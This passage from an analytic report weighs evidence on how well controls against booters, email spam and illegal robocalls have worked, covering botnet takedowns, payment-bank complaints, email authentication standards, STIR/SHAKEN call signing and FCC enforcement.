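Prices can also rise because demand grows. This seems to happen to fake Telegram accounts before elections, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). Sales figures help identify the cause, since a price rise probably means the product has become harder to supply if sales fall, and that demand has grown if sales rise.

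A low price is ambiguous too, because a successful control could make the price fall. If platforms start closing fake accounts within a day, buyers will pay less for them. The cost of an account per day that it works is a better measure. Sellers may also advertise goods that don't exist. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) argues that cheats were so common in the chat rooms where criminals traded stolen data that the rooms were "lemon markets", in which buyers cannot tell good merchandise from bad.

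### What volumes and seized records show

Counting attacks before and after a control comes closer to measuring harm. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police prepare, compared four sets of attack records. Weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 in the records of one network of decoy servers, and from about 55 million to 45 million in booters' own published totals. The effect lasted at most about six weeks.

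Even that may overstate what the police achieved, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable operation. When police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023, none of the datasets showed a significant fall.

The choice of measure also matters. The number of attacks recovered even though visits to the booters' replacement websites stayed 80% to 90% below the old level, so counting visits alone would overstate the operation's lasting effect. Of the 48 booters, 23 never came back, so the operation raised costs enough to drive out many operators, but smaller booters then set up and met the demand. A study that followed only the original 48 would have missed this displacement.

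Visits to seized websites can show how easily customers find a substitute. After the police redirected the seized domains to a warning page, Vu and colleagues logged visits from 653,107 IP addresses. About a quarter of these visited more than one seized site, which suggests that many customers already knew of an alternative. But one person can use several IP addresses, and several people can share one. Bots, which the researchers tried to filter out, made about 15% of visits at first and 40% to 50% by the end.

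Financial records could provide the gain and unit cost directly. Researchers who studied leaked booter databases found that most booters earned very little, while some large ones made thousands of dollars a month. Such records can mislead if the groups that lose them are unusually careless. Operators can also destroy the evidence, and many of the booters that came back in December 2022 had first erased their logs.

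## What changed the economics of spam?

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured an email spam campaign's income without seizing anyone's records. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely). Storm's operators sent their instructions through intermediary machines. The researchers ran eight of these machines and changed the links in the spam that passed through them, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' pharmacy website. They counted a sale whenever a visitor tried to buy something.

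Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails led to 28 sales worth $2,731.88, or one sale per 12.5 million emails and less than $8 of revenue per million. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million, so anyone who had paid them to run this campaign would have lost heavily. Kanich and colleagues inferred that the Storm botnet's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves rather than for clients. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet's activity and that the whole campaign brought in about $7,000 a day. But 28 sales is a small sample, and they warned other researchers not to apply their sales rate to other campaigns.

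Filters already stopped nearly all of this spam at the big email providers. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy emails into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none. But an extra message cost Storm's operators almost nothing, so they could make up for filtering by sending more. Proof-of-work was one proposal for raising that cost, while lawmakers, internet companies, brand owners and email providers tried other approaches.

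### Labels and opt-outs

The US CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, allowed unsolicited advertising by email but required advertisers to identify each message as an advertisement, with accurate sender details and a subject line that was not deceptive. They also had to include their physical address and a way to opt out of further emails.

Two samples of advertising emails, 1,133 messages from June 2004 and 801 from September and October 2006, show how many senders complied.

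| Share of messages with | 2004 | 2006 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A subject line that showed what was for sale | 44.8% | 47.3% |
| A physical address | 33.8% | 10.4% |
| A working opt-out | 35.5% | 11.5% |
| All three | 14.3% | 5.7% |

The subject-line test is stricter than the Act, since a line such as "out?" is uninformative but may not count as deceptive, so the opt-out figures are a fairer measure of compliance. Even those figures overstate compliance, because the samples excluded phishing and other obvious scams. Online pharmacies, the largest group of advertisers, met all three tests in one message out of 179 in 2004 and in none in 2006.

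These figures are shares of messages, so a large increase in illegal spam could have caused the decline even if every honest business kept complying. If the number of compliant messages stayed the same, the share would fall from 14.3% to 5.7% once the rest had grown to about 2.8 times its former volume.

Spammers had a good reason to disobey. Before the federal Act, several US states had required advertisements to begin their subject lines with "ADV:". An email provider could delete every such message with a single rule, so a spammer who obeyed would reach almost nobody. The penalties for disobeying included damages of up to $6 million for wilful violations and up to five years in prison, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. Federal and state authorities and internet providers could bring cases, but recipients could not. US authorities made more than 50 arrests in the Act's first few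 years, but the volume of spam kept growing.

The threat meant more to businesses with a name and an address. *A Common Sense Look At CAN-SPAM*, an official guidance document, told companies that each violation could cost $16,000 and that they would still be responsible if they hired someone else to send their emails. Even so, Word to the Wise's *Let's talk CAN SPAM* (2016) complained that marketers' automated email series often broke the law, 13 years after Congress passed it. This is one practitioner's impression, but it fits the pattern of a rule that catches careless senders and misses criminals.

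The Congressional Research Service's *Spam* cites a 2007 survey in which American internet users said that spam bothered them less than in 2003, although its volume was still rising. Better filters are a more likely reason than the Act, which most spammers were ignoring.

### Disconnecting the servers

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the controllers of six major botnets. Complaints to the company had achieved nothing. On 11 November 2008, the two firms that connected it to the internet cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. The botnets' infected computers around the world still worked but no longer received instructions to send spam.

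Estimates of the drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of known spam sources, saw delivery attempts fall by about 60%. It suggested that the lowest estimates came from places that counted spam only after such blocklists had removed most of it.

Data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers support that explanation. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found that the provider had been rejecting up to 900,000 emails a day because they were addressed to nonexistent recipients. After the disconnection, it rejected about 50,000. The number of emails that blocklists caught also fell by more than spam as a whole. Much of the spam that disappeared was therefore easy to filter, so an ordinary user would have noticed less of a change than the provider did.

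Spam began to increase again after two weeks. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam took four months to return to its old level. If the 60% drop held for those two weeks and then shrank steadily, the disconnection prevented about as much spam as the world normally received in 40 days. That is a large benefit from two companies' decision to drop a customer, but it is a one-off gain.

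Later disconnections reduced spam for less time. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered less than a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline in 2009, and only two days after Real Host did. Spammers had apparently learned from McColo. Martin describes Google data suggesting that they were building sturdier botnets that sent fewer messages, or running botnets below capacity to avoid attention. These precautions reduced their output somewhat, but made the loss of one hosting company matter much less.

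### Finding the banks

Most spammers who advertised goods worked on commission, usually 30% to 50% of each sale, for businesses called affiliate programs, which ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. A program needed domain names, web servers, suppliers and a bank, and any of these might have been a chokepoint.

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and sent automated browsers to visit the sites. They sorted the shops that sold medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software into 45 affiliate programs and brands. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised, and their card issuer told them which bank had taken each payment for the seller.

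Just three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. To calculate that percentage, the researchers weighted each program by how much spam advertised it and assumed that all of a program's shops used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the purchases. They left out pornography and gambling.

Whether a supplier is a chokepoint depends more on the cost of replacing it than on how much it supplies. A single Russian registrar, a company that sells domain names, had supplied almost 40% of the domains, but the spammers could have switched to any of about 900 others.

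| What the program loses | Price of a replacement | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name | Under $1 when bought in bulk | Minutes |
| A web server | Half a cent to 20 cents for an infected computer, or from $30 a month for a host that ignores complaints | Available on demand |
| A merchant account | Set-up fees, plus any sales revenue that the old bank keeps | Five days to several weeks |

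A business needs a merchant account to accept cards, and the account is hard to replace because the seller's bank takes on risk by providing it. When a customer pays by card, the money goes from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank. If the customer later disputes the payment and the seller has vanished, the seller's bank must cover the refund. Banks therefore examine new merchants, and many refuse risky ones. Banks that do accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of the merchants' revenue for 90 to 180 days. Under a 180-day holdback, a program that sells $1 million of pills a month would have $600,000 held back at any time, and it could lose all of it if the bank closed the account over a complaint.

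### What happened when brands complained

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The programs could indeed find other banks. The Latvian bank dropped almost all such merchants in February 2011, and much of the business in Azerbaijan moved to a different bank in the same city. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) found 40 programs using 30 different banks over about two years of test purchases.

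All these banks needed Visa. In 2010, brand owners, payment companies and the White House agreed on a way to use that dependence. A brand owner buys a fake version of its own product and reports the sale to the card network, which traces the seller's bank and tells it to act or face fines. This doesn't require help from the police in places like Azerbaijan. An undercover purchase costs a few tens of dollars, and in most cases the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

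McCoy and colleagues compared what happened after accounts went out of use, with and without a complaint.

| Next result when the researchers tried to buy from the program | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced programs to change banks, which often cost them their holdbacks. Overall, complaints seem to have had little effect on whether a program stopped selling, but the results differed widely between products. For pirated software, purchases ended after six of the 16 accounts that drew complaints (38%), compared with 18% of accounts that did not. For medicines, the figures were 13% and 18%, so complaints had no visible effect on whether sales stopped. All these numbers are small, and some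 shops may have refused orders only because they recognised the researchers.

The software campaign was more thorough. From November 2011, one large software company targeted every program that sold pirated software, and then each new account those programs opened. A bank that accepted one of these programs could expect a complaint almost immediately. Within weeks, a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programs had closed, though two had kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products. This worked because only a brand's owner could complain about sales of its products, and other software companies had not joined the campaign.

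The pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and fewer of them faced complaints, but they still had to adapt to survive. Some replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent so that no brand owner could object, at the risk that customers would not recognise the name. Others disguised their sales by miscoding payments. In 2010, nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study about 70% carried a false one, such as the code for grocery stores. One program demanded photo identification from new customers to keep out undercover buyers, and an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through.

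*Priceless* measures the cost to adversaries much better than the harm prevented, because it tracks merchants rather than the amount of spam people received. It also does not estimate the cost to honest businesses. They probably bore some, because in 2011 Visa began requiring banks to have $100 million in equity capital before taking on new high-risk online merchants, a category that includes lawful pharmacies as well as criminal ones.

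### Why payments were a chokepoint

The method depended on customers who wanted to buy pills and expected to pay by card. At one large online pharmacy, more than 95% of revenue came through card networks. Programs that lost their accounts tried Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin, but by all accounts the software sellers among them failed, because a shopper faced with an unfamiliar payment method can go to another shop.

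It also depended on speed. The complainants could identify an account by making one purchase and close it within weeks, about as long as it took a program to open a new one. If opening a new account had taken ten minutes, even the software company's persistence would have achieved little. The brand owners also had a commercial reason to keep going, which victims of many other crimes lack.

The fraud group with 1,000 agents would be less vulnerable than sellers of counterfeit software. Its victims believe they are helping a friend or making an investment, so the group can talk them into a bank transfer or a cryptocurrency payment. No brand owner makes test purchases from it. Even booters, which had willing customers, switched from PayPal to cryptocurrency. Banks and payment companies may still be the best place to stop the fraud group, but the results for counterfeit software do not show that.

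### Checking the sender's domain

Email's original design lets anyone put any address in the "From" line, so the fraud group could send a message that appeared to come from the bicycle shop. Three standards now let the receiving server check the sender's domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.

1. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the shop publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. It puts this list in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains. The receiving server looks up the list and checks that the message came from a server on it. But SPF checks a return address that the recipient normally doesn't see, so the group could use its own domain there and still put the shop's in the "From" line.
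2. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the shop's server signs each message with a secret key, and the shop publishes a matching public key in the same directory. The receiving server uses the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the signed parts of the message. The signature can belong to any domain, however, including the group's.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes both gaps. A message must pass SPF or DKIM for the same domain that the recipient sees in the "From" line. The shop also publishes an instruction on whether to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

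A spammer can pass all three checks by buying a domain and setting up the records for it. The checks identify the domain that sent a message, but its owner may be dishonest. Caller authentication on phone networks has the same limit.

Authentication becomes more useful when email providers keep a record of how each verified domain behaves. The fraud group then can't use the shop's good record by forging its address. A new domain has no record, so a provider can accept a few messages from it and wait to see whether people report them as spam.

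Suppose a new domain costs $1 and providers block it after 1,000 messages. Storm's pharmacy campaign earned less than $8 per million emails, so it would have needed about 128,000 messages to recover that dollar and would have lost nearly all of it on each domain. The fraud group makes 6 cents per message and would recover the dollar after 17. Domain reputation can therefore ruin a business that depends on enormous volume but barely affect one that earns more from each victim. Either kind of spammer can also try to hijack an account at a domain with a good record.

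### The bulk-sender rules

Gmail began to require some form of authentication from all senders in 2022. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. It adds that more was necessary because many large senders had set up their systems badly, which let attackers hide among them.

Google and Yahoo therefore introduced stricter rules in February 2024. Google's bulk-sender rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Suped's *What are the updated Google bulk sender guidelines and TLS requirements* (2025) lists the requirements, which include SPF, DKIM, DMARC, a low spam complaint rate and a one-click unsubscribe link. The bicycle shop is too small for the bulk rules, though it still needs basic authentication.

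Many senders complied quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. It also cites Google's results that 65% fewer unauthenticated messages reached Gmail users, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. AutoSPF, which sells email authentication services, dates those results to an industry meeting in October 2024, so they cannot be based on a full year of data.

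These figures measure compliance rather than spam. The unauthenticated total falls when Gmail refuses a message, when an honest business fixes its settings, or when a spammer sets up a domain properly. The clearest benefit is that honest bulk email no longer resembles forged email. Gmail can now refuse unauthenticated bulk messages without blocking much mail that its users want. It could not have done so while millions of legitimate senders were failing the same checks.

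The CAN-SPAM Act and Gmail's sender rules both require an opt-out. Under the Act, a spammer who left it out had still delivered the message, and a prosecutor then had to find the spammer. Gmail can act before delivery and doesn't need to know the sender's real name. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes how Gmail slows down email that fails a check and returns an error code that identifies the problem, so a careless sender can tell what to fix. Enforcement became stricter in November 2025, when senders who did not comply began to face temporary or permanent rejection, according to Palisade's *Google's stricter email sender rules (Nov 2025)*.

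These changes have also hurt lawful marketers. Forbes quotes the trade website MarTech as saying that open and click rates for marketing emails have dropped considerably, because the messages now reach mainly people who already engage with the brand. Recipients wanted some of that decline, but a shop is harmed when its newsletter lands in the spam folder by mistake, and Google's compliance figures do not include that harm.

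Spammers still send an enormous amount of email, but little of it is delivered. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported shortly before the bulk-sender rules that Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, which Google said was more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If so, up to about 15 million a day still got through, though Google can only estimate that number because its filters missed those messages. The bulk-sender rules are still in force in 2026, but filters are still necessary because spammers can keep buying new domains.

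## What has reduced illegal robocalls?

The clearest fall in illegal robocalls followed a July 2022 order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks. The order required every American carrier to stop carrying calls from one group that sold bogus car warranties. The FCC later said these calls had fallen by 99%. Earlier bans on the group's leaders had not stopped the calls. The phone network's system for authenticating callers, a counterpart to the domain checks on email, has had much less demonstrated effect so far.

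A robocall is a call that software dials automatically or that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Some are lawful, such as a school's notice that it has closed for snow. Illegal ones include scams and most recorded sales calls to people who never agreed to receive them. Many illegal callers also spoof their number, making the recipient's phone display a number they have no right to use.

### How a carrier signs a call

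Suppose the fraud group wants to phone a pensioner and display her bank's number. It buys service from an originating carrier, which puts the call onto the network. Other carriers may relay the call before the pensioner's own carrier, the terminating carrier, rings her phone. If the call comes from abroad, the first American carrier to receive it is the gateway carrier.

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards that lets the originating carrier vouch for the caller's number. Congress told the FCC in 2019 to make carriers adopt it, with a first deadline of June 2021. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, describes how it works:

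1. The originating carrier assigns the call level A, B or C, depending on what it knows about the caller.
2. It creates a short digital record of the level, the caller's number and its own name. It signs the record, much as DKIM signs an email, and attaches it to the call.
3. The terminating carrier checks the signature.
4. The terminating carrier can then use the level, along with other evidence, to decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

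Level A means the carrier knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number. Level B means the carrier knows the customer but has not verified their right to use the number. Level C covers all other calls, including those from callers with whom the carrier has no relationship, such as calls a gateway passes on from abroad.

The signature proves which carrier made this claim, but the carrier may be mistaken or lying. Lingo Telecom, for example, gave level A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo signed the calls because its customer had said it was entitled to use the numbers, and nobody checked whether that was true.

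Carriers can get permission to sign fairly easily. They need a revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code and an entry in an FCC database. The FCC complains that none of these steps tests whether the applicant is a legitimate business. Carriers also pay an annual fee to STI-GA, the industry body that governs the system. The fee is 0.002705% of revenue, with a minimum of $450 and a maximum of $97,500 (STI-GA, 2026). Any carrier with less than about $16.6 million in revenue therefore pays $450, which would be less than 1% of the fraud group's $60,000 annual profit.

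### What the signatures reveal

The latest figures come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells carriers software for signing calls and stopping robocalls, and it collects data from hundreds of its customers. In August 2026, 54.8% of the calls these customers received arrived signed, the highest share the company has seen.

| Level | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls at this level |
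|---|---:|---:|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The three levels add up to only 47.5% of calls, and TransNexus does not explain the difference.

A level-C call was almost five times as likely as a level-A call to be a robocall, so the level is useful information for the terminating carrier. But level C would be a poor reason to block a call. Of every million calls, about 80,000 had level C, and only roughly 6,240 of those were robocalls. A carrier that blocked all level-C calls would block about 12 other calls for each robocall.

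TransNexus gives no separate robocall rate for unsigned calls, but it reports that 3.2% of all calls were robocalls. If that figure includes unsigned calls, about 3.5% of calls without a reported level were robocalls. That is about twice the rate at level A but less than half the rate at level C, so a signature alone doesn't show that a call is safe.

The ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed and level C to 27%. Of their level-C calls, 69% were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of level-C calls overall. The carrier that signed a call can therefore be a far better indicator of whether it is a robocall than the call's level. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) encouraged carriers to consider each signer's record when they judge calls, much as email providers consider a domain's record.

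The ten carriers had given level A to 89.4% of their calls in September 2025. The apparent improvement since then may come from a change in which carriers were counted, because TransNexus picks the ten each month by their robocall percentage. Some of them may also handle few calls.

None of this shows that signing has reduced robocalls. Carriers mostly give level A to customers they know, and those customers would probably make few robocalls even without signing. TransNexus' rates also don't separate lawful robocalls from illegal ones.

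Calls from invalid numbers are a better test of carriers' honesty, because no customer can have the right to use such a number. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call-analysis software, told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 certain large carriers assigned level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers assigned it to 57%. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had level A or B. This is limited evidence of dishonesty, because a carrier that assigns level B doesn't claim to have verified the number.

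### Why many calls arrive unsigned

The call-signing system works only on networks that carry calls using internet technology. Many small carriers still have older equipment, and a call loses its signature when it crosses their networks. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* describes this as a leading cause of unsigned calls.

TNS (2026) found that 85% of the traffic between seven top carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. An unsigned call may therefore come from a spoofer or from a dentist whose local phone company hasn't replaced its equipment. Terminating carriers can't block unsigned calls without also blocking many legitimate ones.

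The share of signed calls is rising. TransNexus recorded 38.0% in September 2025, and its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) gives 44.9%. The company's sample seems to have grown between January and August, from "well over a hundred" carriers to "hundreds", so the share across the whole network may have risen less than this. If nearly all legitimate calls eventually arrive signed, carriers will be able to treat unsigned ones with much more suspicion, as Gmail does with unauthenticated bulk email.

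### Has the number of calls fallen?

The FCC must report to Congress every three years on how well STIR/SHAKEN works. In its first report, in 2022, the FCC concluded that the system was effective as designed but that its benefits depended on carriers using it properly (FCC, 2024). A system can work as designed without reducing illegal calls. Before its second report, the FCC asked for comments on how to judge effectiveness, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025).

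That second report, released in December 2025, acknowledged that carriers were assigning the wrong levels. The FCC has since cited it as evidence that these errors contribute to inaccurate blocking and spam labels. An honest business can have its calls blocked or mislabeled even if its own carrier signs every call correctly, because other carriers' errors make terminating carriers trust the levels less.

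Estimates of call volume vary widely. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, put the number of US robocalls, including lawful ones, at about 50 billion in both 2021 and 2022 and 55 billion in 2023. ScamVerify, which offers a scam-checking service, gives 29.6 billion for 2025, up 15.6% from 2024. The two companies evidently count different things.

ScamVerify also credits STIR/SHAKEN with cutting volume nearly in half in 2022 and 2023. Its figures can't show that STIR/SHAKEN caused the drop, because the car-warranty order took effect in the same period. Volume later rose while carriers were still extending the system, which also weakens the claim.

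*FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, counts 906,622 complaints to the FCC from 2020 to 2024 and describes this as a significant decrease. People may have received fewer illegal calls, but they may also have stopped answering unknown numbers or stopped complaining. Losses remain large. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recorded $948 million in reported losses to fraud by phone call in 2024, with a median loss of $1,500.

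### Lists and fines for callers

The FTC opened the National Do Not Call Registry in 2003, and it now holds more than 250 million numbers. Telemarketers must check it at least every 31 days, and they pay for access if they call more than five area codes. Charities, political campaigns and pollsters are exempt.

The Do Not Call registry cannot block a call, so it works only on callers who check it. It has spared people many lawful sales calls, at some cost to honest telemarketers. It may also help people recognise fraud, because someone on the list has good reason to distrust an unexpected sales call. But fraudsters can call every number on the list without checking it or paying for access.

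Regulators have collected only a small share of their fines for illegal robocalls. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in fines for illegal telemarketing and robocalls since 2015 and had collected $6,790. The FCC can't sue to collect unpaid fines itself, so it has to refer those cases to the Justice Department. The FTC did better, collecting $121 million of the $1.5 billion in penalties it had won since 2004, or about 8%.

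These collection rates don't measure deterrence directly, since a lawful telemarketer may obey the rules because it fears a fine. But the expected penalty was close to zero for a caller with hidden assets or an overseas base.

### The car-warranty order

Telemarketing bans had already failed to stop the car-warranty group. Two of its leaders were under lifetime bans when, according to the FCC, the group made more than five billion robocalls in three months of 2021. The recordings warned people that their car's warranty was about to expire.

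In early July 2022, the FCC wrote to eight small carriers and told them to stop carrying the calls. On 21 July, it ordered all other US carriers to refuse the group's traffic. The group therefore couldn't just switch to another willing carrier, because the carriers further along the route also had to refuse the calls.

The FCC fined the group nearly $300 million in August 2023. The calls had almost stopped by then, so the fine can't explain the fall. The order may not be the only cause, though, because Ohio's attorney general sued the group in the same month that the FCC issued the order.

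The campaign was also unusually easy to trace. One group made an enormous number of similar calls through a few carriers, so investigators could recognise the calls and identify their route. A group that placed 20 carefully researched calls a year to finance directors would be much harder to find this way.

Total robocalls did not fall when the warranty calls did. YouMail's estimate of the total was almost the same in 2022 as in 2021, and it rose in 2023. Other callers may have taken over the capacity the warranty callers had used, or unrelated campaigns and lawful calls may have grown. The order clearly stopped the warranty calls, but nobody has shown that it reduced robocalls overall.

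### Tracing calls and removing carriers

To block a group's calls, investigators first have to find the carriers that let them in. In a traceback, the Industry Traceback Group, a private body under FCC oversight, asks the carrier that delivered a suspicious call which carrier handed it over, then asks that carrier the same question, and so on back to the source. A call that passed through five carriers may take five requests. A surviving signature identifies the carrier that signed the call, so investigators can skip most of these requests. According to STI-GA, signing has made tracebacks faster, and this works even if the carrier assigned the wrong level.

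Identifying a carrier that originates illegal robocalls achieves little if other carriers keep accepting its calls. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other carriers had learned from repeated tracebacks that SK Teleco was originating scam calls, but kept carrying its traffic. Carriers earn money from call volume, so they lose revenue when they refuse a customer.

The Robocall Mitigation Database gives the FCC a way to force carriers to act against illegal calls. Since 2021, the FCC has required carriers to file details of their business and how they prevent illegal calls, and it has gradually extended this requirement to all carriers. A carrier may accept calls directly only from others in the database. This allowlist puts the duty to check on carriers that want to stay in business.

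The database had more than 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Entry has been easy. Each carrier describes its own precautions, and the FCC considers the present standard, "reasonable steps", too lax. It also worries that carriers return after it removes them.

Removal can be quick once the FCC decides to act. On 2 September 2026, the FCC (2026) removed 14 carriers and gave all others two days to start blocking them. The 14 had failed to correct faulty filings or explain why they should stay. Those failures made them easy to remove but don't show that they carried many illegal calls, since some may just have been badly run.

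An earlier, much larger action had little effect on the signing system. In December 2024, the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 filings that broke its rules. STI-GA looked for the same companies among the carriers allowed to sign calls and found only 52 possible matches. Some had another valid filing under the name of an owner or affiliate, and others quickly filed again. By the end of 2025, only seven had lost their permission to sign as a result. Mintz reports that carriers removed in August 2025 need the FCC's approval to refile, which should make returning harder.

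STI-GA has been stricter about collecting fees. In 2025, the system's administrator withdrew signing permission from 99 carriers that hadn't paid their fees and from 99 that hadn't supplied the revenue data needed to calculate them. It later reinstated 60 of these carriers. The FCC points out that STI-GA has never permanently withdrawn permission on its own initiative for any other reason, although it has acted after FCC enforcement and has persuaded some carriers to correct their signing. Fraudulent carriers that pay $450 and file their forms on time have therefore been unlikely to lose permission unless the FCC acts first.

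### Ways around the controls

Call signing made owning a carrier more useful to illegal callers. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that most illegal calls now start inside the United States, because illegal callers have set up their own American phone companies. Such a company calls the victim and then connects the call over the internet to a scammer abroad. The call doesn't pass through a gateway as a foreign call, and the caller's own company chooses its attestation level.

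Internet phone companies can also obtain phone numbers directly, and a scammer with a supply of real numbers does not need to spoof one. The FCC (2025) found that illegal callers had used the growth in these companies to get around signing and traceback, and it tightened the conditions for access to numbers.

TNS warns that fraudulent calls can also obtain level A through SIM boxes. A SIM box holds many mobile SIM cards and places calls through them, so the calls look as if they come from ordinary mobile customers. The carrier may even be right that the SIM card's user is entitled to the number. Rules on registering SIM cards address this problem more directly than signing does.

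SIM boxes can send text messages too, and voice signatures don't cover those. The FTC recorded $470 million in reported losses to text scams in 2024, more than five times the 2020 figure. The increase is consistent with scammers moving from calls to texts, but doesn't prove it. Texting may have become more profitable for other reasons, and many scams use both, with a text to find a victim and a call to take the money.

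### Stricter checks on carriers and customers

In two proposals in spring 2026, the FCC blamed much of the problem on carriers' failure to check whom they serve. The first proposal, which the FCC adopted in April, concerns callers. The draft published beforehand, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), asks whether carriers should have to collect a name, physical address, government identification number and second phone number from every new or renewing customer. High-volume callers would also have to explain how they plan to use the service. Carriers already have a general duty to know their customers, but the FCC has never specified what they must do to meet it.

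The May proposal adds detailed duties to know the upstream provider, meaning the carrier that hands over the calls. Before accepting another carrier's traffic, a carrier would have to:

- collect and verify the other carrier's legal name, real business address and financial details
- identify its leaders and anyone who owns at least 10% of it
- ask about criminal or regulatory investigations in the past five years
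- monitor its traffic and cut it off if it was likely to be a source of illegal calls.

Checking carriers should take far less time than checking callers. The FCC counts 471 million retail phone connections in the United States but only 10,872 carriers in its database. Checking each connection once for five minutes would take about 39 million hours. If each carrier instead spent ten hours checking each of 20 upstream carriers, the total would be about 2.2 million hours.

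Illegal traffic also seems to be concentrated in a tiny fraction of carriers. ZipDX, a conferencing company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in its data, and 45 accounted for 90%. Other data might give different numbers.

Whether those carriers are a chokepoint depends on how quickly their owners can replace them. Suppose a sham carrier costs $5,000 to set up and brings in $1,000 a day. If other carriers cut it off after two weeks, its owners make $9,000 and can start again. If they cut it off after three days, the owners lose $2,000. The FCC hopes to make sham carriers less profitable by raising "the costs they must incur to appear legitimate" and the chance of discovery. It also asks whether STI-GA should have to act within ten business days of receiving evidence, though the carrier in this example would still make a profit in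 that time.

The May proposal would clarify when a carrier may assign level A. A carrier could do so if it had given the customer the number, or if the customer showed a certificate from the company that had. The standards now let each carrier decide what counts as a right to use a number. The FCC believes this vagueness is the primary reason for wrong levels, though it also calls dishonest carriers the main driver. Clearer rules would help with careless carriers, but a dishonest carrier could still sign false claims until somebody removed it.

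The FCC would enforce these duties with base penalties of $2,500 for each call that resulted from a failure to check an upstream carrier and $1,000 for each call with an improper level. At $1,000 a call, Lingo would owe almost $4 million for its 3,978 calls, which an established company might be able to pay. The car-warranty group made five billion calls, and the penalty at $2,500 each would be $12.5 trillion. No one could pay that, so fast removal is a more credible threat to sham carriers.

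The FCC expects the May proposal's costs to be "minimal" for carriers that already take their duties seriously. Its cost-benefit section gives no dollar figure for compliance and no estimate of how many illegal calls the rules would prevent, and asks the industry for evidence on both, including the effect on small carriers. The July proposal on the database calls the extra cost of filing similar information "likely negligible", but only if the May rules already require carriers to collect it.

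The Voice on the Net Coalition, which represents internet phone companies, argued for flexibility and fewer fixed requirements. The FCC asks whether it should issue guidance instead of fixed requirements and protect carriers that follow it from penalties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026), the FCC is also considering the same protection for carriers that use effective AI systems to check customers and stop illegal calls.

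Small carriers have less money and fewer staff for new equipment and paperwork. TNS says these barriers were legitimate but are fading, partly because of products like the one it sells. The signing fee also takes a larger share of a small carrier's revenue. A carrier with $1 million in revenue pays 0.045% of it and one with $100 million pays 0.0027%, neither of which is a heavy burden.

Delays and wrongful refusals may harm honest carriers and callers more. During the federal government shutdown in 2025, new carriers had to wait for permission to sign calls because the administrator couldn't check FCC databases. Convo, a video relay provider that lets deaf people make phone calls through sign-language interpreters, warned the FCC that its users' calls might receive level C. Other carriers could then block the calls or label them as spam.

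## Do identity checks keep criminals out?

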